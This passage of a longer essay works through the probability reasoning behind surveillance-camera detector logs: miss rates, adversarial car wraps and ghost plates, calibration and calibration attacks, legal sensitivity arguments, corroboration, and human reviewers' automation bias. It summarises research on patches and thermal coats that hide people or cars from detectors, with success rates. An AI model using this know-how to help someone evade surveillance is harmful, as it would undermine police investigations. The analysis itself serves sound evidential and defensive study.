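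Faked passes weaken reports instead of silences. Suppose nobody hides, but in 5% of the hours without a car, someone shows the camera a pattern that produces a car entry 80% of the time. The probability of a false report rises from 0.02 to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.059, and the likelihood ratio of a report falls from 47.5 to 0.95 / 0.059, or about 16. Though rare, the fakes cause about two thirds of the false reports. Given a silence, the chance that a car passed stays at 5%.

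### Where the investigator starts

The assumption of even odds matters as much as the camera's accuracy. Suppose an investigator searches the logs of 100 gates for a car that passed one of them, so that each gate starts with a 1% chance of being the right one. With 30% evasion, she can expect, on average, 1.98 false reports from the 99 wrong gates and 0.785 true reports from the right one. The chance that a given report is correct is then 0.785 / (0.785 + 1.98), or 28%, although its likelihood ratio is still 39.

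Strong evidence from elsewhere can outweigh a silence. If a witness makes it 90% likely that a car went in, the odds are 9 to 1 before anyone checks the log. An empty log cuts the chance to 31% if nobody evades. With 30% evasion, the odds are 9 × 0.219 = 1.97, a 66% chance, so the car probably did go in.

### Why the evasion rate moves

The share e describes drivers like the one under investigation, and it can be very different from the share among all drivers. British "ghost" number plates illustrate this difference. They look normal to a person, but a coating or an altered character stops infrared plate readers from reading them. They defeat plate readers rather than object detectors, but their users face the same choice as someone considering buying a wrap.

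*Crackdown on ghost number plates urged over threat to 'national security'* (Lancefield, December 2025) reported an estimate that up to one in 15 vehicles may use plates designed to evade the readers. The Week's *Ghost number-plates*, citing The Telegraph, dropped the "up to" and stated that one in 15 cars uses ghost plates. Lancefield's description of evasive plates includes cloned ones, which carry another car's registration. These belong with the faked passes because they log a car that wasn't there.

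If one in 15 cars passing the gate used an evasive pattern, a silence would leave an 8% chance that the car had passed, hardly more than with no evasion. That figure is right for a car picked at random. The UK Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* reports that people use illegal plates to dodge speeding, parking and clean air charges, and that organised criminals frequently use them to move illegal goods. The Week reports that they are becoming more popular with drug traffickers. Neither gives the share of traffickers who use them, and it can't be calculated from the average. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 cars belong to serious criminals, and that 600 of those and 6,067 of the others have evasive plates. The overall rate is about one in 15, but an investigator looking for one of the criminals should use 60%. The silence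 then leaves a 28% chance that the car passed.

The most direct way to find out how many drivers evade a number plate camera is to add a second kind of sensor that they don't evade. Auto Express' *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic* describes trials of MAV Systems cameras that compare infrared with colour images. One near the Dartford Crossing, east of London, identified more than 1,000 ghost plates in a day, and others recorded from 400 to almost 2,000. The article gives no traffic totals, so these counts can't be turned into rates, and they come from trials of a product that the company presumably hopes to sell.

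Who evades follows from what they gain. The pattern in the example raises the chance of a miss from 5% to 60%, so it is worth using on a single pass if:

0.55 × G > K

G is what the driver gains by staying out of the log, and K is the cost of the pattern, including the risk that a police officer notices it. The left-hand side is £55 for a £100 charge and £27,500 for a load of drugs worth £50,000. At any likely price, the people with the most to hide, who are also the people investigators most want to find, buy the pattern first.

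G also depends on the investigators. A smuggler gains little by staying out of the log if officers always check other evidence, but a great deal if they close an inquiry when the log is empty. An evasion rate measured while officers distrusted silence may therefore be far too low once they start to trust it. The measured rate can also become too high. Witnesses easily remember a garishly wrapped car, and if police start stopping such cars, K rises and fewer drivers will use the wraps.

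The miss rate a isn't fixed either. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeatedly pitted patches against retrained detectors, and both kept improving. The miss rate also depends on the operator's settings. *CDUPatch* (2025) found that its patch succeeded more often as the confidence threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.7, so an operator who raises the threshold to get rid of false reports also makes evasion easier.

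### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A log entry usually comes with a confidence score, and it is tempting to read that as the answer and skip the calculation. That works only if the detector is calibrated for images like those from the gate. The usual measure of the gap between confidence and correctness is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate:

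ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of predictions in the bin that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose 60 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, while 40 boxes have an average confidence of 0.4 and 16 are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

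Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites findings that detectors built on deep neural networks are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that their calibration is generally worse at the edges of an image than in the middle. A car at the corner of the frame may therefore have a less trustworthy score than one in the centre. Developers can correct some of this after training by using labelled images to learn how often detections with each score are correct. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a comparison in which such a correction beat a detector trained for calibration by more than 7 points.

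A correction learned on one set of images can still be wrong at the gate because cars may be rarer there. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) explains that a classifier's probabilities lean towards the mix of classes in its training data. If only the mix differs, the correction is simple:

true odds = score odds × (odds at the gate / odds in the test images)

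A detector might be calibrated on images in which half of the candidate boxes contain a car, then used at a quiet gate where only one in 100 does. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the calibration images. At the gate, the odds are 9 × (1/99), or about 0.09, so the box has about an 8% chance of containing a car.

An operator can avoid the problem by treating the score as evidence and measuring its likelihood ratio on site. The next table splits the example's 95% and 2% into bands by the highest score in the hour. The last column assumes the same faking as before, with every successful fake scoring above 0.9.

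| Highest score | If a car passed | If no car passed | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 60% | 0.2% | 300 | 14 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 25% | 0.6% | 42 | 44 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 10% | 1.2% | 8 | 9 |

A score above 0.9 is much stronger evidence than a middling one when there are no fakes, but weaker evidence when there are, because fakers optimise for a high score and nobody does this for ordinary cars. A rule that sends only doubtful scores to a human reviewer would let every fake through.

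### The missing score for an empty road

When a detector misses a car, it draws no box, so its silence, as Lane notes, comes with no confidence score to check. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) concluded that nobody can calibrate a detector's scores against recall from its output alone, because the output doesn't include the objects it missed.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) uses the objectness scores of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, to calculate the probability that a region contains no object. The calculation treats the scores in a region as independent and multiplies the pixels' probabilities of being empty. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.9915, close to the worst possible value of 1. The multiplication probably caused this error. If each of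 1,000 pixels has a 99% chance of being empty, the product is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, even for a region that is almost certainly empty.

Their own detector estimates how densely objects are likely to lie at each point in the image. The probability that a region A contains no object's centre is then:

P(A is empty) = exp(−∫_A λ(ξ) dξ)

where λ(ξ) is the estimated density at point ξ. If the density over the road adds up to 0.05 expected cars, the road is empty with a probability of about 95%. On German street scenes, the ECE for regions of 1,000 pixels was between 0.002 and 0.003. When the test was whether any part of an object reached into the region, it rose to between 0.07 and 0.11. The price was a somewhat lower detection score, with a mean AP of 49 to 55 against 59 for Faster R-CNN.

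A log that recorded "no car, 95%" would be more useful than an empty one, but the reported tests used ordinary street, drone and indoor images. A pattern that lowers objectness in other detectors could presumably lower the density estimate too, in which case the log would record a high probability that the road was empty while a car wrapped in that pattern drove along it.

### What an attack does to calibration

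Calibration is an average over images that nobody selected for their scores, so it doesn't cover images an attacker has chosen that way. If 100 ordinary boxes score 0.9 and 90 of them are correct, the detector is calibrated at that score. If an attacker then adds 20 posters, each optimised to produce a false box that scores 0.9, only 90 of the 120 boxes (75%) are correct, including none of those from the posters.

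*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that an attacker can change an image classifier's confidence without changing the label it assigns. The attack alters an image slightly, checks the model's confidence, and keeps the change if the confidence moves in the wanted direction and the label stays the same. A classifier of German traffic signs was right on 97.2% of images before and after the attack, but its average confidence fell from 98.0% to 59.1% and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.019 to 0.396. The attack needed a median of 103 queries to the model and no access to its internals.

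A classifier's label can be correct even when its confidence is low, but a detector with an operating threshold of 0.75 doesn't log a box at 0.59. An attack that only lowers confidence would therefore work as a hiding attack, though Obadinma and colleagues altered the pixels digitally, which is easier than doing the same with a print.

Such changes are also hard to spot. On a set of everyday pictures, one tool for recognising attacked images scored 90.1 against the ordinary version of the attack but only 54.2 against the version that lowers confidence. A score of 50 is no better than guessing. The researchers also tested a wide range of defences and recalibration methods and found significant limitations in how well they worked.

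Attacks can leave a detection system confident as well as wrong. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports that attacks on software that recognises AI-generated pictures raised the share of generated images that passed as real from 1.0% to 35.6%. The expected calibration error, which measures the gap between the software's confidence and its accuracy, rose to about 0.25, and the software was overconfident about the images it got wrong. Yet a summary measure of how well it separated generated from real images fell only from 0.997 to 0.938. A supplier could quote that last figure honestly, but a buyer could not tell from it how many generated images the software missed.

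### Would the log have been different?

Two claims can be equally probable but not equally well supported. Suppose a car has driven through the gate on 39 of every 40 nights for years. Without a camera, the chance that a car drove in last Tuesday is 97.5%. A report from the detector also gives a probability of 97.5%, assuming even odds beforehand and 30% evasion. Many people would accept the report as evidence about Tuesday but hesitate to rely on the statistic.

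*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses this hesitation through a standard puzzle in which a bus causes harm. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In another, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will base a finding on the witness but typically not on the market share, although the risk of error is the same.

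Their explanation is a condition called Sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would still have been 70%. Similarly, someone who believes that a lottery ticket has lost because the odds are a million to one would believe the same of the winning ticket, whereas someone who has checked a newspaper probably wouldn't.

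A report from the gate camera passes this test, because if no car had come, there would have been no entry 98% of the time. An empty log passes it for ordinary cars, which the system logs 95% of the time, but fails it for cars with a pattern, which the system misses 60% of the time. Its value as evidence therefore depends on which car the investigator has in mind. Suppose the only person with a reason to be there at that hour was a burglar whose car has a pattern. If the burglar had driven past, the log would probably still be empty, so it is poor evidence that the burglar stayed at home. The same log can be good evidence that the night porter, who drives an ordinary car, stayed at home.

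### Replies to the sensitivity argument

Enoch and colleagues largely accept the reply that the law should care about accuracy. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They choose the second and call the other choice "knowledge fetishism".

Enoch and colleagues offer another defense of the law's caution, based on legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying, and courts convict on that figure alone. A man outside the gate will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Punishment can deter him only if obeying the law would spare him from it, which is the same "would have been different" condition as Sensitivity. They concede that incentives are often more complicated.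 A bus company deciding how carefully to train its drivers isn't in the same position as the man at the stadium, and evidence of motive seems to raise the same problem, although few people object to it.

The incentive argument has some force when the log is empty. If police clear anyone the cameras didn't record, a person who buys a pattern that defeats detection already has most of an alibi for whatever they do next. Clearing people on this basis therefore encourages evasion and weakens deterrence among those who evade.

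Other philosophers answer that beliefs based on statistics alone are defective, and that this should count against convicting on them whatever the effect on accuracy or incentives. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) report that the legal scholar Michael Pardo argues for a different condition, called Safety, though they doubt its value. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. The two conditions give different results for a gate that no car has used for years, where someone has unplugged the camera. The belief that no car passed last night is safe, because a car there would be extraordinary. It isn't sensitive, because the log would have been empty even if a car had passed. Which condition a court should want is still disputed, but Sensitivity is the better test of what a log adds, because only Sensitivity exposes the unplugged camera.

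Sensitivity is also less precise than the likelihood ratio because it gives only a yes or a no. Philosophers have found many counterexamples to it as a requirement for knowledge, so Enoch and colleagues rely only on the claim that something like it is desirable. An investigator who has the miss rates loses little by using the ratio, and can save the question "would the log have been different?" for cases where nobody has measured anything.

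### How forensic scientists state the weight of evidence

Forensic laboratories already report evidence in this form. *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Netherlands Forensic Institute, 2015) describes a guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes that bases reports on competing hypotheses and likelihood ratios. The Netherlands institute has worked this way since 2010. In the United States, SWGDAM (2025), a working group that advises the FBI on DNA testing, has guidelines for reporting likelihood ratios. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance on interpretation covers practitioners who give evidence beyond a court's own knowledge, whether or not they consider themselves expert witnesses.

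According to NIST material on forensic reporting, under the European guideline an expert should assess the value of the findings without giving an opinion on which hypothesis is true. For the gate, the expert would state how much more probable an empty log is if no car passed than if one did. The probability that a car passed also depends on the starting odds, which come from the rest of the case.

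The choice of hypotheses matters a great deal here, because "a car passed" covers two very different situations. An expert can separate them:

- An empty log is about 20 times more probable if no car passed than if an ordinary car did (0.98 / 0.05).
- It is about 1.6 times more probable if no car passed than if a car with a working pattern did (0.98 / 0.60).

Both figures come from tests, and neither requires the expert to guess how many drivers evade. The investigator, who knows something about the suspect, can then weigh them.

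A likelihood ratio is itself an estimate. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* treats the ratio as having a true but unknown value that the expert estimates from samples, and rejects the view that it should express the expert's personal probability. On this account, the expert should also report how precise the estimate is. If the 5% miss rate came from 3 misses in 60 passes, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, and the "20 times" could be anything from 7 to about 94. We can't calculate such an interval for the evasion rate, because nobody has drawn a random sample of burglars.

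### When nobody knows the evasion rate

An investigator who can't estimate e can still calculate the result at its lowest and highest possible values and report the range. At the gate, a silence leaves a 5% to 38% chance that the car passed. The investigator needs a reason to narrow that range. For a delivery firm with nothing to hide, assuming 0% to 5% evasion gives a chance of 5% to 7%. For a driver whom police have already caught with ghost plates, assuming 50% to 100% evasion gives 25% to 38%.

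The more useful step is to find the evasion rate at which the decision would change. Suppose the investigator will stop looking at this road if the chance that a car passed is below 10%. She might arrive at that figure from costs. If checking the road takes two days of work, and wrongly dropping it would cost 20, then checking is worthwhile above 2 / 20. The rate at which the decision flips is:

e* = [(t / (1 − t)) · (1 − f) / o − m] / (a − m)

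- t is the highest chance she will tolerate, 0.10.
- f is the probability of a false report, 0.02.
- o is the starting odds, 1.
- m and a are the miss rates, 0.05 and 0.60.

This gives (0.1089 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 10.7%. She now needs to know only whether the evasion rate among drivers like the one she is looking for is above or below about one in nine.

| Highest chance she will tolerate | Evasion rate at which the decision flips |
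|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 35.5% |
| 40% | never |

At a tolerance of 5%, three evaders in a thousand are enough to change the decision, so in practice she can't rely on this camera's silence. At 40%, the decision stays the same even if every driver evades. Between those tolerances, the decision depends on how likely this driver is to be evading. If the plausible range for that likelihood includes the point where the decision changes, she shouldn't base the decision on the silence.

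How well the pattern works is often just as uncertain. With a 10% tolerance, the flip point is 6.9% if the pattern hides 90% of passes and 23.6% if it hides 30%. Testers who don't know how well a new pattern would work can at least report both figures.

The same method applies to a report that someone may have faked. Starting from even odds, an officer who needs a 95% chance that a car passed needs a likelihood ratio of at least 19, so the probability of a false report can be no higher than 0.95 / 19 = 0.05. Fakes raise it to that limit when they occur in about 3.8% of the hours without a car. That rate would be absurdly high at a quiet private gate, but it might not be at a gate where someone has already complained of cloned plates. An officer who knows only that this camera reported a car can't reach 99%, because the report gives at most 97.9% even when nobody fakes anything. A report with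 a score above 0.9 gives 99.7% without fakes, but the chance falls below 99% once fakes occur in more than about 0.5% of the hours without a car.

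## When to require corroboration, and what counts as independent

When a decision depends on how many drivers evade detection and nobody knows that number, an investigator needs other evidence. A general rule could require corroboration before anyone acts on a detector's report or the lack of one.

### The argument for a general rule

The argument has four premises:

1. Evasion works.
2. The user cannot see from the output whether it has happened.
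3. Errors are costly.
4. A second source would expose them.

The experiments on clothing and cars support the claim that evasion works, at least for hiding attacks. But a corroboration rule is worthwhile only if people use the patterns. In the gate example, when the detector registers no car, the chance that one passed is 5% if nobody evades and 18% if 30% of drivers do. An officer asking about an ordinary delivery van should use a figure near 5%, so a rule requiring corroboration every time the detector registers nothing would cover many cases that hardly need it.

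Users can't see evasion in a bare log. If the system saves images, they often can, because anyone who opens the images before the system deletes them can recognise a wrap or a poster.

The consequences of an error range from a wasted glance at a screen to a driver facing armed police. Because checking takes hours and may give a real suspect time to leave, this range supports checking some outputs but not all.

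The claim that a second source would expose errors is the weakest of the four. It holds only if the second source doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Two cameras running the same model can both miss the same wrapped car, and an officer who counts them as two sources will be overconfident.

### The case against a general rule

People often rely on a well-tested instrument without corroboration, as when a shopkeeper charges by the weight on the scales. Inspectors check the scales for tampering because a dishonest trader would gain from a false weight. People could rely on a detector alone in the same way if a defence lowered its miss rate for patterned cars to the 5% that applies to ordinary ones. The detector at the gate would then miss 5% of cars, whatever share of them were patterned. None of the defences described so far reached that level against attackers who knew about them.

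Evasion attacks also barely weaken positive results, so requiring the same corroboration for positive and negative results would put much of the effort where evasion makes little difference.

Another objection is that human checkers make mistakes too. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces and asked whether each pair was the same person. The pairs of different people came from the false matches of four commercial face matchers. Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the matchers make at a loose setting and 21% of those they still make at the strictest setting tested. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

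From these figures, the likelihood ratio for the reviewer's agreement is 67 / 8.5, or about 8, at the loose setting and 67 / 21, or about 3, at the strict one. The human check adds less at the strict setting because only the closest lookalikes remain, and those are also the most likely to fool a person. The strict setting still produces far fewer errors overall. The real ratios are probably higher, because Edakoth and colleagues chose the hardest pairs at each setting and trained examiners would probably do better. But the photographs were of passport quality, which street cameras rarely match.

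Finally, weak evidence can satisfy a formal rule. If the rule requires two sources, an officer can meet it with a second camera that is on the same pole and runs the same software, or with a vague statement from someone who saw "a car like that". The file then looks complete, so nobody has a reason to investigate further.

### A demand that grows with the stakes and the claim

Between checking everything and checking nothing lies a rule of proportion. A check is worth its cost if:

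q · x · H > W

- q is the chance that the output is misleading.
- x is the share of such errors that the check would expose.
- H is the harm from acting on a misleading output.
- W is the cost of the check, in the same units.

Suppose the check takes two days of work and exposes every error. When there is no report at the gate, q is 18%, so the check is worth making if the harm exceeds about 11 days of work. After a report, q is 2.5%, and the threshold is about 80 days, roughly seven times as high. Nobody can convert a wrongful arrest or a death into days of work, but such harms are so large that, under the formula, any check with a reasonable chance of exposing an error is worth making.

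The kind of claim also affects which check is worth making:

| Claim | When the output may be enough | What a check should add as the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| Something was there | Someone has looked at the stored image | A source other than images, if a decoy is plausible |
| Nothing was there | Site tests gave a low miss rate and nobody involved had a reason to hide | A source that an adversarial pattern doesn't affect |
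| It was of a certain kind | The label only sorts footage for review | A person's own label, given before seeing the software's |
| It was this individual | The match only suggests whom to investigate | Evidence of identity that doesn't come from the same plate or face |

Under a sliding scale, an officer in a hurry can easily persuade himself that the stakes are low, whereas a supervisor can quickly check whether he followed a fixed rule. Evaders may also learn which outputs nobody verifies. An organisation can limit both problems by listing in advance the actions that always need corroboration and leaving the rest to judgement.

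### Why two silent cameras may count as little more than one

Suppose a second camera further along the road into the industrial estate has the same miss rates and the same 2% rate of false reports, and it also reports nothing. The likelihood ratio for one camera reporting nothing is 0.219, so an officer might multiply the two ratios to get 0.048 and conclude that the chance of a car has fallen from 18% to about 5%.

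That multiplication is valid only if a miss by one camera doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Here it does. If a car passed, the probability that the first camera was silent is 0.215, and 0.18 of that comes from cars with a pattern. A car that the first camera missed therefore has an 84% chance of wearing one. The second silence needs a likelihood ratio that takes this into account:

P(second silent | C, first silent) / P(second silent | no C, first silent)

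If a car passed, and a pattern that defeats one camera always defeats the other, the probability that the second camera is silent given that the first was is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 0.85. If no car passed, that probability is 0.98, because false reports from bushes and reflections occur separately at each camera. The second silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.86, and the two silences together have a ratio of 0.219 × 0.86 = 0.189. The chance that a car passed is then about 16%.

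The next table compares possible second sources. All of them are silent, and each has a 2% rate of false reports.

| Second source | Chance that a car passed |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Second camera, wrongly treated as independent | 5% |
| Second camera, defeated whenever the first is | 16% |
| Second camera, for which a pattern works or fails separately, 60% of the time | 10% |
| Sensor in the road that misses 20% of all cars | 4% |
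| Sensor in the road that misses 5% of all cars | 1% |

Even in the fourth row, where the pattern has a separate chance of failing at the second camera, the result is twice the officer's 5%. The driver decides once whether to use a pattern, and that decision affects both cameras. A mediocre road sensor that detects the metal of a passing car does better than either camera because the paint doesn't affect it.

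A second camera that shares the first one's weakness would expose only about 15% of the first camera's misses. Consulting it takes the officer two days, as the better road sensor does. The second camera is worth that time only if the harm exceeds about 72 days of work, compared with about 12 for the sensor. A rule that simply requires two sources would accept the two cameras, even though there is a 16% chance they missed something when neither detects anything. It would reject the road sensor on its own, where that chance is only 5%.

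Two reports can also have the same cause. Under the earlier assumption that someone shows the camera a fake car in 5% of the empty hours, a single report means a 94% chance that a car passed. Treating a second camera's report as independent raises this to 99.6%, but if a fake that fools one camera always fools both, the true figure is 96%.

### Other cameras

An investigator can judge a proposed source by identifying what could have made the first output wrong and asking whether it would make the new source wrong too. If the concern is an adversarial pattern, a second camera running the same model helps mainly if it films from a different direction. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt, for example, lost much of its effect 30 degrees off the camera's axis.

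Checking with a different model helps, but how much is hard to predict. Clothing that Yan and colleagues designed to fool YOLOv8 hid people from YOLOv9 in 13.6% of simulated cases and from Mask R-CNN in 78.7%. If those rates applied to the second camera at the gate, there would still be a 3% to 13% chance that someone was there when neither camera raised an alert.

### Thermal and combined sensors

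A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a pattern printed to fool an ordinary camera should have little effect on it, but thermal detectors can be attacked too. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put heat-insulating patches inside a coat so that the wearer's thermal image contained dark squares, and used an optimiser to choose the layout. Eight volunteers turned on the spot 3 to 7 metres from the camera. YOLOv9, retrained on thermal images, missed the wearer in 80.1% of frames indoors and 76.9% outdoors. The rates were 7.1% and 8.4% for ordinary clothes, and 26.5% and 23.0% for a coat with randomly placed patches.

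The threshold in this test was 0.7, and a lower one would have produced fewer misses. The coat's effect also fell quickly beyond 8 metres. Against six other detectors, the coat worked in 19% to 50% of frames, and a coat designed against three detectors at once worked in 57% to 68%. Both figures are for thermal detection. In visible light the coat looks like ordinary clothing, so a visible-light camera beside the thermal one would probably still detect the wearer.

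In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a thermal patch on people and found that its success depended heavily on the background. It hid its wearer in 94% of cases indoors, 82% in front of vegetation and 53% in urban scenes. A version designed for vegetation reached 91% there but only 31% in urban scenes, so the researchers also built a panel that switches between patterns electrically. In digital tests on seven detectors, the success rate ranged from 24% with YOLOv8 to 86% with RetinaNet. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the method has no coordinated effect in visible light.

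That limitation makes corroboration more useful, because someone who wants to fool both kinds of camera normally needs two disguises. Suppose that the gate's figures applied to people on foot, and that a thermal camera there missed 5% of ordinary visitors. If no evader had a thermal disguise and neither camera detected anyone, there would be a 1% chance that somebody had passed. If one evader in five also had a thermal disguise that worked 77% of the time, the chance would be about 4%.

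Some detectors combine visible and infrared images before deciding whether an object is there. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, found that simple patches did little against them, because when a patch fooled one sensor, the other usually captured enough evidence to locate the object. Random patches succeeded in only 3% to 9% of cases against COMO, one such detector. *CDUPatch*, which exploits differences in how colours absorb heat, succeeded in 24% to 55%.

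Their own attack, CamoShift, succeeded in 57% to 66% of cases against COMO on four image collections, and in 59% to 91% when they designed it on one detector and tried it on another. It adds a camouflaged patch and moves the object slightly in the infrared image, so the two images no longer line up. The researchers used software to cut the object out of the infrared picture, fill the gap and paste the object back beside it. They say the shift represents the mismatch between two sensors in a moving scene, but a driver can't control that mismatch. Without the shift, the camouflaged patch succeeded in 44% of cases on one of the collections. The higher figures are therefore better evidence of what someone who can tamper with the video feed could do than of what someone with a wrapped car could do.

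A combined detector also loses useful information if it logs only its final decision. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using disagreement between visible and thermal images as a warning sign. An operator can do this only if the system runs a detector on each image and saves both results. A thermal detection with no matching detection from the colour camera is a good reason to review the footage.

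Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar with radio waves, so both respond mainly to an object's shape and material, which a printed pattern changes little. Lidar detectors have their own weaknesses. Zhu, Huang and colleagues mention attacks that put an optimised object on the roof of a simulated car or aimed a laser at the sensor, but wrapping a car does neither. Lidar may be no better than a camera against a full-size physical decoy, because the decoy has the right shape.

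### Records that don't come from images

A toll payment, a fuel receipt, a keycard entry or a phone's connection to a nearby mast can all support the claim that someone was there, and no pattern on a car can create or erase them. The lack of such records is weaker evidence of absence than it seems, because a driver who plans well enough to buy a wrap may also leave the phone at home and pay in cash. The same motive can therefore explain why several unrelated sources have no record.

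A record can also be a copy of the detection it seems to confirm. If one police force forwards an alert and another enters it in its own database, a search of both forces' databases will return two entries from one camera. A patrol note that says a van was "reported in the area" may also just repeat the alert. An investigator has to trace each record back to whoever or whatever first observed the event.

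### People who check the machine

Having a person watch the raw footage is often the best inexpensive check on a detector, because adversarial patterns are designed to fool software and a person still sees a car under the paint. But some of the conditions that cause human errors also affect the software. An article in The Champion, a magazine for American defence lawyers, cites studies in which people recognised faces less accurately when the image was blurred, had fewer pixels or showed the face from further away. At night and at long range, the reviewer and the detector may therefore miss the same person.

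The reviewer's judgement may also depend on the machine's because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, participants followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% to 9.0% of cases, depending on the group. The experiment measured only whether people accept a wrong answer, whereas an officer with an empty log may fail to look because the system reported nothing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety critical signals* (2026) argues that a person who trusts a system is poorly placed to notice what it leaves out. This is a prediction based on older research, including a review of clinicians who deferred to wrong automated advice.

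Automation bias is not inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. A trained analyst with time to look may resist the software's answer better than an online worker does, but this may not hold at the end of a night shift.

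Telling people to ignore an algorithm's answer doesn't seem to stop it from influencing them. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment in which people compared two faces while seeing a made-up answer of "same", "different" or "unresolved", attributed to an algorithm. The answers influenced them even though the experimenters had asked them to disregard the information. Made-up answers attributed to another person had a similar effect, so a second officer who already knows the first officer's conclusion isn't an independent check either.

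Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, had 149 people act as facial examiners and compare a picture of an offender with three candidates that software had supposedly found. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face scored 98 as most similar to the offender, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the one scored 84. The scores did not change whom they picked, since each candidate got about a third of the choices. In the other task, the candidates came with randomly assigned background notes. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man described as a past offender, about twice the share for either other candidate.

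All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second picked one. The two tasks differed in the race of the faces as well as in the kind of information, so the experiment can't show that notes mislead people more than scores do. The participants were not professionals, but experts can be misled too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was.

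### How to keep a review blind

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the software show the candidates in random order, without background notes, and reveal its scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. If the examiner then changes the decision, the file should show the change. A qualified colleague who doesn't know the first decision should repeat the comparison. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't be the offender, such as people who died before the crime. An examiner who picks one of those faces has clearly made an error.

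The same idea works for footage from a silent camera. A supervisor can give the reviewer clips from several nights, including some in which test cars drive past, without revealing which night matters or what the log contains. The test cars give the reviewer a reason to keep looking and show how often that person misses a car. If the reviewer finds 19 of 20 test cars and nothing on the night in question, the investigator can compare the reviewer's estimated miss rate of 5% with the camera's.

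For a positive report, the reviewer should see the image without the box and label, and write down what it shows. A description such as "a poster on a pole" is more useful evidence than agreement with the caption "person".

### The witness who has seen the candidate

Suppose a face matcher searches a large database for a man filmed during a robbery and returns a candidate. An officer shows the candidate's photograph to the shopkeeper, who says this is the man. The file now appears to contain two identifications.

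The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, defines an eyewitness identification as one in which a person who saw an event "testifies from memory". The shopkeeper does remember the robber. But the software chose the candidate because he looks like the robber, so the shopkeeper is likely to find the face familiar even if the candidate is innocent.

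In an invented example, the shopkeeper would recognise the real robber 70% of the time, but would also mistake an unrelated man for him 5% of the time and a close lookalike 40% of the time. If the police found the suspect through a tip unrelated to his looks, the shopkeeper's "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 and would raise a 50% chance of guilt to 93%. If the face matcher found him, an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike, so the ratio would be 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 and the chance would rise only to 64%.

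The way the officer asks can weaken the evidence further. In a proper lineup, the police know that most of the people are innocent, so a witness who is guessing will often pick one of them. As Stewart and Kukucka point out, a list of the software's candidates contains only suspects, so any choice will seem to confirm the search. If the officer adds that the computer was 98% sure, the witness may also rate the face as more similar. Participants in their study did so, but they were comparing photographs and had no memory of a crime, so the result applies to witnesses only by analogy.

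A witness's description of a person or vehicle is independent if she gave it before anyone showed her the system's result. The investigator should therefore take her statement first and record the times of the statement and the search. If she mentions something the software didn't use, such as a voice, a limp or a dent on the side away from the camera, a match on that detail is far stronger evidence than another opinion about the face.

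## What police rules and courts require

Police can use a detector's output as a lead, as grounds for a stop or arrest, or as proof at trial. American law sets a different test for each use. The newer rules, which legislators and judges wrote with software in mind, mostly guard against false matches. They give little guidance on what a log with no matches proves.

### Leads, arrests and proof

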